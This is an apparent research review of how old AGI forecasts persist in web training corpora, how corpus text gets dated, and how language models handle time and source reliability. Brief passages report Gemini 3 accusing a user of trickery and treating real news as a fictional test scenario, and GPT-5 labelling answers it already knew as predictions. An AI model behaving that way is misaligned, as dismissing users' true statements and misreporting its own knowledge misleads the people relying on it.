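Suppose someone posted an essay on a personal website in March 2003, with the date under the title, predicting that programmers would write a seed AI "within ten years". Common Crawl, a foundation whose copies of the web supply much of the text in public training corpora, has scanned the web regularly only since 2008, so the essay would be at least about five years old when first captured. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures in the archive, 112.7 billion of them with at least 500 characters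 of usable text. Each capture is recorded under the date of the crawler's visit, so a 2015 capture of the essay would be dated 2015.

Next, software extracts the main text and discards menus and page headers, sometimes including the date. Filters then remove whatever doesn't look like ordinary prose. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes these filters for C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. One filter deletes every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in punctuation. It would delete "Posted March 14, 2003" and the date line of an SL4 message. Another filter drops pages with fewer than five sentences. Mailing-list archives often give each message its own page, so a long post with a bad forecast could get into the corpus while a short reply correcting it did not.

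A date inside a full sentence would stay in the text, but many documents don't contain one. In the Wikipedia collections used in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), fewer than 2.5% of articles mentioned the year of collection. Without its date line, the 2003 essay's "within ten years" could mean 2013 or 2035.

Other people also copy the essay. Some put up mirrors, as Wei Dai did for the Extropians archive, and others quote whole paragraphs in their replies. Each copy has its own address and often a later date. For example, MinibearRex reposted a 2008 summary in 2012. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of their debate in 2008, but the book version came out in 2013.

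Language models now produce retellings too. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector for AI-generated text on two large corpora. Its estimates were flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. If one of these newer pages repeats a claim from 2003, a reader can't tell how old the claim is, even from the page's true publication date.

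Developers try to remove duplicates, but many get through. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports pairs of documents in C4 that differed only in their spacing, although C4's makers had tried to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. It also reports exact duplicates in RedPajama, an open corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's LLaMA models.

The makers of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, deliberately left some duplicates in. They removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. According to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), they had tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, but this left them with worse text, including more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A page that was already online in 2013 therefore had 96 chances to enter the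 corpus, while a page from 2024 had only a few. This favors old pages that have stayed online, though not necessarily old writing overall, because Common Crawl doesn't fetch every page each time and many old websites have disappeared.

### How old the text in a corpus is

To estimate the age of the text in C4, Dodge and colleagues took a million random web addresses from it and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, had first indexed each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. The rest included a "non-trivial amount" of text written 10 to 20 years before the 2019 snapshot, almost exactly the period of early AGI writing. If the sample is representative, the remaining 8% would be about 29 million of C4's 365 million documents, covering all subjects.

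The true number could be higher. The Internet Archive sometimes indexes a page many months after its creation, and it had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses. An essay from 2003 that moved to a new address in 2014 would also count as text from 2014.

Cheng and colleagues found a way to estimate which version of a source a model has mainly learned from, even when its developer keeps the training data secret. Their method uses **perplexity**, which is the training loss averaged over the tokens of a text and then put through the exponential function:

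perplexity = exp(loss / N)

Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about each next token is the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" takes about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited pages and collects the version of each that was online in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, it measures the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version, discards the highest and lowest 2.5% of results, and averages the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's **effective cutoff** for Wikipedia. For example, a model that has mostly seen the 2019 wording of these pages will have the lowest perplexity on that wording.

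For some models the method gave the expected date. The Pile, an older open corpus, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, counted three times, and models trained on the Pile best matched the Wikipedia of that month. RedPajama included a copy from March 2023, but the model trained on it best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the test pages and found that over 80% were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, whose newer snapshots still contain a lot of old text.

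Blocking a website doesn't necessarily keep its text out of the training data. The RefinedWeb corpus excludes every page on wikipedia.org, but a model trained only on part of it still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. Removing them from the Pile eliminated the deliberate repetition of the 2020 Wikipedia, and a model trained on that version had an earlier effective cutoff.

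Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on five models whose training data ran to December 2023. Two OLMo 2 models best matched Wikipedia as it stood in September and October 2018, and three Llama models best matched versions from between May 2019 and November 2020.

A model whose effective cutoff is 2018, because it best matches the 2018 version of Wikipedia, can still know about events in 2023. Other tests estimate the date after which a model's answers about events become unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put this date at September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

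These results are about sources that change or grow, so the idea of an effective cutoff applies to pages that people revise, such as LessWrong's entry on seed AI. Even after LessWrong's editors update that page, models may keep learning mainly from older copies. The idea doesn't apply directly to an essay from 2003, because the essay has no newer version for a model to match.

Studies of newer corpora have mostly sorted text by crawl date, which doesn't show how old a page was when the crawler found it. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead counted how often each year followed the word "In" in the training data of OLMo 2. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. This is weak evidence that much of the text is old, because people still write about the financial crisis of 2008.

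### Working out when someone wrote a text

There are four common methods of **source dating**, and each makes its own kind of mistake.

| Method | Date it gives | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl date | When a crawler fetched the page | Too late, often by many years |
| Archive date | When an archive or search engine first found the address | Too late, and missing for many pages |
| Metadata | The date in the page's code or in a library catalog | Too late for reposts, too early for a series dated by its first issue |
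| Wording | The period that the vocabulary and names seem to fit | Too late if an editor added notes, too early if a recent text uses old terms |

Crawl dates are good enough for keeping later knowledge out of a model, but they are much less useful for recognizing old claims. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 to test how well models predict stock prices without having seen the outcome. They pointed out that a page crawled in 2015 might date from the 1990s, but this didn't matter for their purpose, because a page fetched in 2015 can't contain news from 2016. The usual labels can also be misleading. *SciTBERT* (2026), for instance, uses the year of the Common Crawl snapshot as a web document's "production timestamp". The snapshots in its corpus begin in 2013, so the 2003 essay would appear at least ten years younger than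 it is.

Crawl dates still give some indication of when a text was written. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's crawl and found that each model predicted text from nearby crawl years better than text from distant ones. But some of the differences between years come from the crawler. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded the range of websites it visited. One newer corpus, Nemotron v2, has no date field.

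Combining several sources gives a better estimate of a page's date. The tool Carbon Date looks for the first tweet linking to a page, the first archived copy and other early traces, according to *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on time and question answering. Each trace shows that the page existed by a certain date, so the earliest reliable one is the best estimate. The method assumes that somebody notices a page soon after it is published. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) justified its use of search-engine dates with this assumption, which is reasonable for a news story but not for a page from 2003, before Twitter existed.

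A web page's metadata can give a precise date that is wrong. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) collected news articles from June and July 2025 and found a publication time, to the minute, for 84.3% of them. But in 2.9% of its records, a web archive had captured the page before the stated publication time. Those dates may have come from later edits, or the software may have picked up the wrong date. Personal websites from the early 2000s are probably much harder to date this way, because their authors often wrote the pages by hand and followed no standard for marking the date.

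When a text has no recorded date, its wording may be the only evidence of when it was written. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on classical Chinese books written before 1840, but the available collections had no publication dates. Liu first dated many of the books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty, because his surname is written with the same character. When the resulting model was given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it began to write the name of the next reign.

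For the second attempt, Liu had a language model classify most of the books by their titles, categories and opening characters. Liu also deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. A search for the same names then found almost none, but this showed only that the deletion had worked. Liu then searched for clues that the cleaning rules had not used, and found at least four entire books from after 1840 and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

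Anyone who tried to date writing about AI by its vocabulary would have the same problem. A text that mentions ChatGPT must be at least partly recent, but one that uses the terms "seed AI" and "hard takeoff" may have been written in 2001, or in 2025 by someone who learned them from older texts.

### What happened when researchers tried to keep later text out

The language model talkie is a good test of source dating because its developers took great care to get the dates right. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers selected documents by date and also filtered the corpus with a classifier they built to detect words and phrases from later periods.

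Some later facts still got into talkie's training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The larger version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explained that this can happen when a modern document has the wrong date in its metadata, or when a later editor added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. They also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages were prone to inserting modern facts into old text.

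The leak seems to have been small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat version of talkie on 1,025 events after 1930. The model never gave both the correct year and correct further information. When the year wasn't required, it succeeded on 0.9% of the events, or about nine. On 719 earlier events, it scored 34.5% with the year required and 53.3% without, so ignorance of history in general doesn't explain the low scores on later events.

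Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, with a cutoff of 1913, and traced two leaks of later information into it, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. In both cases, the source was a later volume of a long-running series that the library catalog had dated by the year the series began.

Filtering by date therefore works well but not perfectly, even when researchers have library catalogs and prioritize accurate dating. Developers of an ordinary assistant have less reason to date text accurately, because they want their model to know about both 2003 and 2026 and would include a 2003 essay even if it looked like one from 2015. Talkie's mistakes are also easy to notice, because any mention of the United Nations reveals one. An outdated forecast in a modern model's answer is harder to notice, since the model is supposed to know about old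 forecasts.

### How much of a corpus is early AGI writing

Nobody appears to have published a count of early AGI writing in any large training corpus, or a breakdown by period of an AI forum's share of such a corpus. The available figures give only a rough idea of the scale.

*The Washington Post* built a tool that shows how much of C4 comes from a given website. The programmer Simon Willison used it to find that his blog contributed 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total. Published studies of C4 don't seem to give a figure for lesswrong.com, and one would be hard to interpret because it would combine posts from 2009 with posts from 2019, and essays on AI with essays on dieting or probability. It would also exclude the SL4 and Extropians mailing lists and every copy of a LessWrong post on another website.

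Harley-ml's *lesswrong* dataset contains 26,517 LessWrong posts from 2009 onward, totaling 96.4 million tokens. A larger collection, *lesswrong_260509*, has 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. If FineWeb contained exactly one copy of every post in the smaller collection, they would make up about six of every million tokens. Most LessWrong posts are from after 2010 and many are not about AI, so the early AGI writing among them would be a much smaller share. The mailing lists, personal websites and repeated copies from different snapshots would add to the total.

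Text that makes up a tiny share of the corpus can still strongly affect what a model learns about a narrow subject. Almost nothing on the web mentions seed AI, and much of what does comes from this circle or from people responding to it. When someone asks a model about seed AI, the old writing's share of the text on that subject probably matters more than its share of the whole corpus. On a broader question, such as whether AI will take people's jobs, recent news and research would far outweigh the early writing.

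Researchers could measure both proportions, because C4 and FineWeb are open to anyone and the archives of the old mailing lists still have the date of each message. They could search a corpus for passages from those messages, much as Cheng and colleagues searched for old versions of Wikipedia pages, and then check what share of the copies still had a date and what share came with the author's later corrections.

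## How a model represents time and chooses between old and new answers

A model may have learned both an old answer and a new one, and questions often don't mention a year. Researchers have mostly studied how models choose by testing facts that change on known dates, such as who holds an office or which club a footballer plays for. These experiments show how a model can learn the current answer and still give an outdated one, though they didn't use early writing about AGI.

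### Why models often give older answers

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with Wikipedia tables that list facts by year. They used GPT-4 to turn the tables into questions and kept 20,148 that had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had training data up to September 2022, but when the questions didn't mention a year, its answers fit 2019 best.

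Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "Real Madrid" and the model writes "Real Madrid CF", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

The largest Llama 2 model averaged 17.2 out of 100 when Zhao and colleagues graded its answers against the correct ones for 2022. The average rose to 55.9 when they graded each answer against whichever year it fit best. Many of the model's wrong answers had therefore been right at some point.

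They also designed a score that gives partial credit for an answer that is only slightly out of date:

decayed F1 = the largest value, over all years i, of F1ᵢ × α^|i − j|

Here j is the target year, F1ᵢ is the score against the correct answer for year i, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the credit shrinks. They used α = 0.8. Suppose the target year is 2022 and the model names someone who left office in 2019. The answer matches 2019 perfectly but is three years out of date, so it scores 1 × 0.8³ = 0.512, or about half credit. If that person were still in office in 2022, the answer would get full credit, even if they had taken office in 2001. The score penalizes answers for being out of date, regardless of when they first became true. A good reader of early AGI writing likewise has to distinguish superseded claims from merely old ones.

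Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model use its newer knowledge. They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and showed the model five examples with up-to-date answers, which raised its F1 for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, raised it to 27.9, 62% above the original 17.2. The 5,000 fine-tuning examples had answers from 2022 but never mentioned the year.

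The fine-tuning probably helped the model use facts it had already learned. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers from random years instead, its answers didn't shift toward the present.

But even after fine-tuning, the model's score for 2022 answers was only about half its score when an answer from any year counted as correct. It may never have learned some of the newest facts, because its training data contained too little about them. This would also help explain why 2019 was the easiest year to shift its answers to. Fine-tuning could also shift them further back, and training on answers from 2010 made the model's score for that year 2.8 times as high.

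Post-training can accidentally make a model's answers more outdated. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a standard collection of questions and answers that had nothing to do with dates, its answers shifted toward 2017. They suspected this was because the people who built the collection had relied on information from about that time.

In another version, they taught the model to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by a year and its answer. This version scored slightly lower for 2022 but highest when an answer from any year counted as correct. Stating the year also lets readers see when the answer may be out of date, which would be useful when a model answers questions about AI.

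### Two versions of the current year

To choose current answers, a model needs some estimate of what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this estimate in two ways and found that the results can differ for the same model.

The **associative current year** is the year implied by a model's choice of verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model will probably write "was", and after "In 2040 there" it is more likely to write "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" after each year with those of "is", "are" and "will". They defined the associative current year as the first year for which the present and future verbs are more probable than the past ones.

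The **declarative current year** is the year a model gives when asked directly. The researchers averaged the results of ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year.

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by only 0.85 years on average. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years, but it was designed to date a model's knowledge of a single source, such as Wikipedia, rather than the whole corpus.

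Base models were much less reliable when asked directly for the year. The smaller OLMo 2 model, whose training data ran to 2023, gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. The stated year also didn't consistently match the most frequent years in OLMo 2's pretraining data, 2008 and 2010. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both OLMo 2 models gave 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations, the model gave 2223.

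Much of the text that mentions 2008 presumably describes it in the past tense, and a model learns the tense along with the year. So a corpus full of references to 2008 doesn't make the model treat 2008 as the present.

### Why changing the date in the prompt isn't enough

Developers often put the date in the **system prompt**, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well this works by writing "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. They used a small OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned to expect such a prompt. For eight of the years, they also tried changing the model itself, either by fine-tuning it on conversations with shifted years or by editing its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

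| Change | Effect on the declared year | Effect on the associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | Matched in 94.6% of cases | Matched in 1.7% of cases |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Matched one of eight targets |
| Editing weights to change the declared year | Matched all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing weights to change the associative year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

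With 1988 in the system prompt, the model would give the year as 1988 but still write about 2005 in the past tense.

This is probably because a model learns the two kinds of year in different ways. During pretraining it sees many sentences that pair a year with a verb, and it learns which tense goes with which year, much as it learns which capital goes with which country. In the larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single component of the network's internal activity that carried this information. When they replaced it with the same component from a sentence about a different year, the verb usually changed tense to match. This association depends on the year in the sentence itself, and a line in the system prompt does little to change it.

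The researchers found no comparable mechanism for the declared year. For example, different parts of the network mattered for "What is the current year?" than for "Current year:". The model learns to answer such questions mainly in post-training, and when the system prompt contains a year, the model can repeat that year.

The 1.7% figure comes from one small model. In a test of nine others from the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest Qwen model moved its associative year to the target in 53.3% of cases, but no other model reached 40%. Larger models weren't reliably better, since a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters reached only 1.1%.

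A model with an accurate associative year can still give outdated facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about the most recent instance of each of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Winter Olympics. The base models gave the current answer only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. A model can use the right tense for 2023 and still name PyeongChang, the 2018 host, as the most recent one.

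The tense result is mildly reassuring for early AGI forecasts that name a year. A model trained on data up to 2026 will tend to write about 2010 in the past tense, which gives it a clue that a plan to build a seed AI "by 2010" is out of date. The phrase "within ten years" gives no such clue, and neither does a present-tense sentence about how AI works.

### When a model doubts the date

Companies tell their models different things about how current their knowledge is. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares two published system prompts. A prompt for Anthropic's Claude gave its knowledge cutoff as the beginning of August 2025 and instructed it to tell people that it often can't know about later events and to suggest a web search. The prompt for xAI's Grok read, "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Search can supply newer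 information, but the model's own knowledge still comes from training, so this instruction could make Grok too confident about what it has learned.

A model asked for its own cutoff often gives a date that is too early. In *LLMLagBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 instead of the January 2025 date Anthropic had stated, and Grok 4 gave October 2023 instead of November 2024. One possible reason is that when developers collect the data, the web still has little text about the last few months before the cutoff.

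Sometimes a model rejects the correct date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it during a test that the year was 2025. The model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet access at first. It accepted the date once it could look up current information.

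The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar problem that arose when its author used Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, according to a summary of its reasoning. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether this was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text a model reads.

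These are anecdotes about one model, but they show how outdated knowledge could persist. If a model treats real news about AI as implausible because its training data contained nothing similar, newer evidence may not be enough to correct an old belief.

### How a year in the question selects a fact

When a prompt includes a year, a model can use it to choose between answers. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with "Real Madrid", and the same sentence with 2020 should end with "Juventus". In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters make this choice.

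A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a set of numbers called its state, and a mechanism called attention copies information into that state from earlier tokens. Niwa and colleagues found that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes.

In the early and middle layers, the model adds information from the year to its representation of the sentence's subject, "Cristiano Ronaldo". By the middle layers, the state at the end of the name already favors the club he played for in that year. The words "played for" then determine which parts of the attention mechanism carry that information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

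To test this route, Niwa and colleagues ran pairs of sentences that differed only in the year. They copied the state at the end of the name from one sentence into the other, as in moving the 2010 state into the 2020 sentence in the Ronaldo example. This made the 2010 answer more likely and the 2020 answer less likely, with little effect on answers for other years. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect. So the model mostly uses what it has learned about that particular person in that year.

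From the middle layers onward, the last word of the prompt, "for", also takes in information directly from the year, without going through the name. At first, this information hardly favors either club. MLPs in the upper layers, which process each token separately, turn it into a preference for the right club. When Niwa and colleagues stopped these MLPs from responding, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

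The effects of the two routes roughly add up. In three of the models, the combined effect was within 5% of the sum of the separate effects, and in the fourth the difference was 7%. Both routes helped with 73% to 82% of the questions that at least one route helped with. Questions about who held an office depended more on the route through the subject, while questions about sports teams depended more on the direct route.

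The study covered only English sentences that began with the year, and only facts that the models already got right. Word order matters because these models process text from left to right, so their representation of a subject can't include information from a year that comes after it. In "What did researchers expect of AGI in 2001?", the year can't change the representation of "AGI" by the first route. The model could still combine the two at later words, but Niwa and colleagues didn't test this.

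A bigger problem for early AGI writing is that a model must first learn which claims belong to which year. The web has plenty of dated text about where Ronaldo played, but if most copies of a claim about seed AI have lost their dates, adding "in 2001" to the question may do little to help the model select claims from that year. If the question contains no year, neither route applies.

### Old words and modern hindsight

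Vocabulary can also make a model respond as if it were in a different period, even without a date. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. It had apparently taken on the persona of someone who would use those names.

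Early AGI writing also has distinctive vocabulary, including "seed AI", "hard takeoff" and "Friendly AI". Fine-tuning a model on text full of these terms might make it answer other questions about AI as if it were 2001. But people still use some of them, so they are a weaker sign of their period than archaic bird names. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, unlike mentioning "seed AI" in a question. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether either one makes a model answer as if it were 2001.

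Making a model answer accurately as if from the past is much harder. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They used a separate model to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates clustered in the 21st century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples of the old style worked no better than showing it one.

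A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the period, fooled the dating model, but people were harder to fool. In another test, Underwood and colleagues chose subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as the disease beriberi, which many writers then blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book of the period. They chose the real text 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from GPT-4o without fine-tuning 10% of the time.

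Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers contained obviously flawed remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known". Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require pretraining only on text from the period. Luo and colleagues later built their model with a 1913 cutoff this way.

Hindsight is less obvious when the answer is a number or a name. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The correct answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because it has learned about the later postponement.

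The same thing happens when researchers explicitly ask a model to ignore what happened later. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each question, the model had to choose a value and label it as already known or predicted. Without a date in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled 39% of the facts as already known. When the prompt asked it to answer as of the month before, this fell to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It was still using what it had learned about the outcomes, but now labelled its answers as predictions.

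GPT-5's reports about its own knowledge were also unreliable when the prompt had no date. It picked the right value for 76% of 1,340 facts chosen so that simple guessing strategies would do badly. But over the full set of 2,226 facts, it reported knowing the value only 38% of the time. When it reported not knowing, it still picked the right value in 61% of cases, compared with about 27% by chance.

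This matters for anyone who asks a model to judge an old forecast fairly. Suppose someone asks how reasonable it was in 2009 for Shane Legg to expect so much from deep learning. A model that has learned about deep learning's success may find his reasoning more convincing than an otherwise equally informed reader would have in 2009. Asking the model to imagine that it is 2009 may stop it from mentioning that success, but probably won't stop the knowledge from affecting its judgment.

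### What models know about newer AI systems

A model can also be out of date about AI without having read anything from the 2000s, because AI keeps changing after the model's training data ends. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, measured how much this matters. They asked models to estimate what share of the questions on a benchmark (a standard test) a named AI system would answer correctly, then checked how often these estimates ranked the stronger of two systems higher.

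Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon picked the better of two systems 77% to 80% of the time when both were released before the model's cutoff. Always picking the newer system is right 64% of the time. Claude did almost as well with only the systems' names as with full descriptions, so it had evidently learned a good deal about particular systems.

Shan and colleagues then compared how well models ranked systems released before and after their training cutoffs. The numbers below show how many percentage points better or worse the models did than the rule that newer is better.

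| Model making the estimate | Systems released before its cutoff | Systems released after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +14 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

The older two models were tested on different benchmarks from the newer two, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The result for GPT-4.1 also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. When each benchmark counts equally, its 21-point advantage before the cutoff becomes a 4-point disadvantage after it.

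Missing knowledge explains only part of the loss in accuracy, because newer systems are also harder to rank. A simple statistical formula based on features such as a system's name, developer and release date lost about as much accuracy on them as Claude did. Claude's remaining advantage came from ranking systems by Anthropic and OpenAI against those by other developers. Within either group, it did no better than ranking by release date.

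Ranking systems is also easier than estimating how capable each one is. In a small pilot with 13 cases involving systems released from June 2026 onward, Claude's typical error was 30 percentage points, compared with 32 for always guessing 50%. Claude had some ability to predict which new system was likely to be stronger, but almost none to predict how well it would do, which is what a question such as "Can AI do this yet?" requires. Thirteen cases are too few to be sure of this result.

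Claude Opus 5.5 has a training cutoff of June 2026, so its training data can't include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from that November. Without a web search, it might repeat Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 remark that the problem probably wasn't close to being solved. The model would treat the remark as current because nothing in its training data contradicted it.

### Claims that have no end date

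All of these experiments depend on knowing which answer was correct at a particular time. Zhao and colleagues could penalize an outdated answer because their tables showed when it had stopped being true, and Qian and colleagues could look up the interest rate for a given month. Forecasts and arguments about AI seldom come with a date when they stopped being true.

Yudkowsky's prediction of a singularity between 2005 and 2020 is one of the exceptions, because it had a clear end date, which has passed. The expectation that programmers would write an AI's first concepts by hand had no such date. It lost support over many years as neural networks improved, and experts disagreed about it during that time. The idea of a takeoff within days, which remains untested, has no end date either, nor does the orthogonality thesis, which isn't about events.

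Answers about who holds an office or which club a footballer plays for change because the world changes. Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010, so the old answer was correct for its time. When opinion shifts on whether an AI could improve itself, it is usually because people have learned something new about a question whose answer has stayed the same. A model that treated every claim as true for its period would wrongly conclude that a mistaken claim from 2001 was correct in 2001.

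Medical guidelines are a closer comparison, because experts revise them as the evidence changes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' accuracy collapsed when they were asked what an older guideline had recommended. The study suggests that training may have made the models forget the older advice. The comparison is still imperfect, because a guideline has an issue date and an official replacement, while no organization revises the arguments about AGI and withdraws the old version.

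A developer could still fine-tune a model to prefer the latest answer, as Zhao and colleagues did. This would help with questions about who holds an office, but their study tested only short factual answers. The same preference could do harm on questions about arguments that experts have dismissed and may later revive, as happened with self-improving AI.

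## How a model learns which sources and which corrections to believe

A person reading an old argument about AI can check who made it and whether anyone has since shown it to be wrong. Pretraining has no separate step for these checks. A model learns from a mailing-list post and a journal article in the same way, by predicting the next token. There is some evidence that models still learn to rely on some sources more than others, and weaker evidence that they learn from corrections.

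In this section, a model "believes" a claim if it answers related questions as though the claim were true. For example, a model that believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would tell a tourist who wanted to see it to go to Rome.

### How a model can learn to trust a label

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave a model information from two sources, one always right and one always wrong, to see whether it would learn to treat them differently. They started with questions about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, "What did Cleopatra do?" became "What did xyz do?", and the answer was still "Queen".

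They also wrote short definitions that matched strings to names. Each definition began with a tag, another random string with no meaning of its own. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from questions, answers and definitions, all as separate documents. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that "abc" was Socrates while the answers about "abc" described someone else. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings, with no questions about them, so the tag was its only clue to whether a definition was true.

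When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new strings, it was more likely to answer as the definition implied if the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with different random strings. The researchers call this effect **implicit meta-learning** because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

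The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well but used the unreliable ones less when it answered questions. This is encouraging because it means a model could in principle learn to write a convincing SL4 message without treating SL4 as a good source on how AI works.

The researchers also tried a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage. Oddly, when they asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with this unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on both stages' data at once. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. If so, it might not discount a copy of a bad source on an unfamiliar website.

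The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. This is partly because a model must already have learned some facts, such as that Socrates never lived in Britain, to detect a false definition. In a simpler version of the experiment that used numbers instead of people, a far smaller model that had never been trained on ordinary text also showed the effect, though weakly.

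A trusted label can also outweigh the evidence. In one variation, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. A model might similarly put too much trust in what a website says about AGI because the site is usually right about probability or statistics.

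Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they found a clue in the gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the network's weights. They compared the push from a definition, a, with the push from a question about the same string, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if both push in the same direction and 0 if the pushes are unrelated. In a model that had been through only the first stage, it was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag. Learning one of these definitions therefore also moved the model toward the matching answers.

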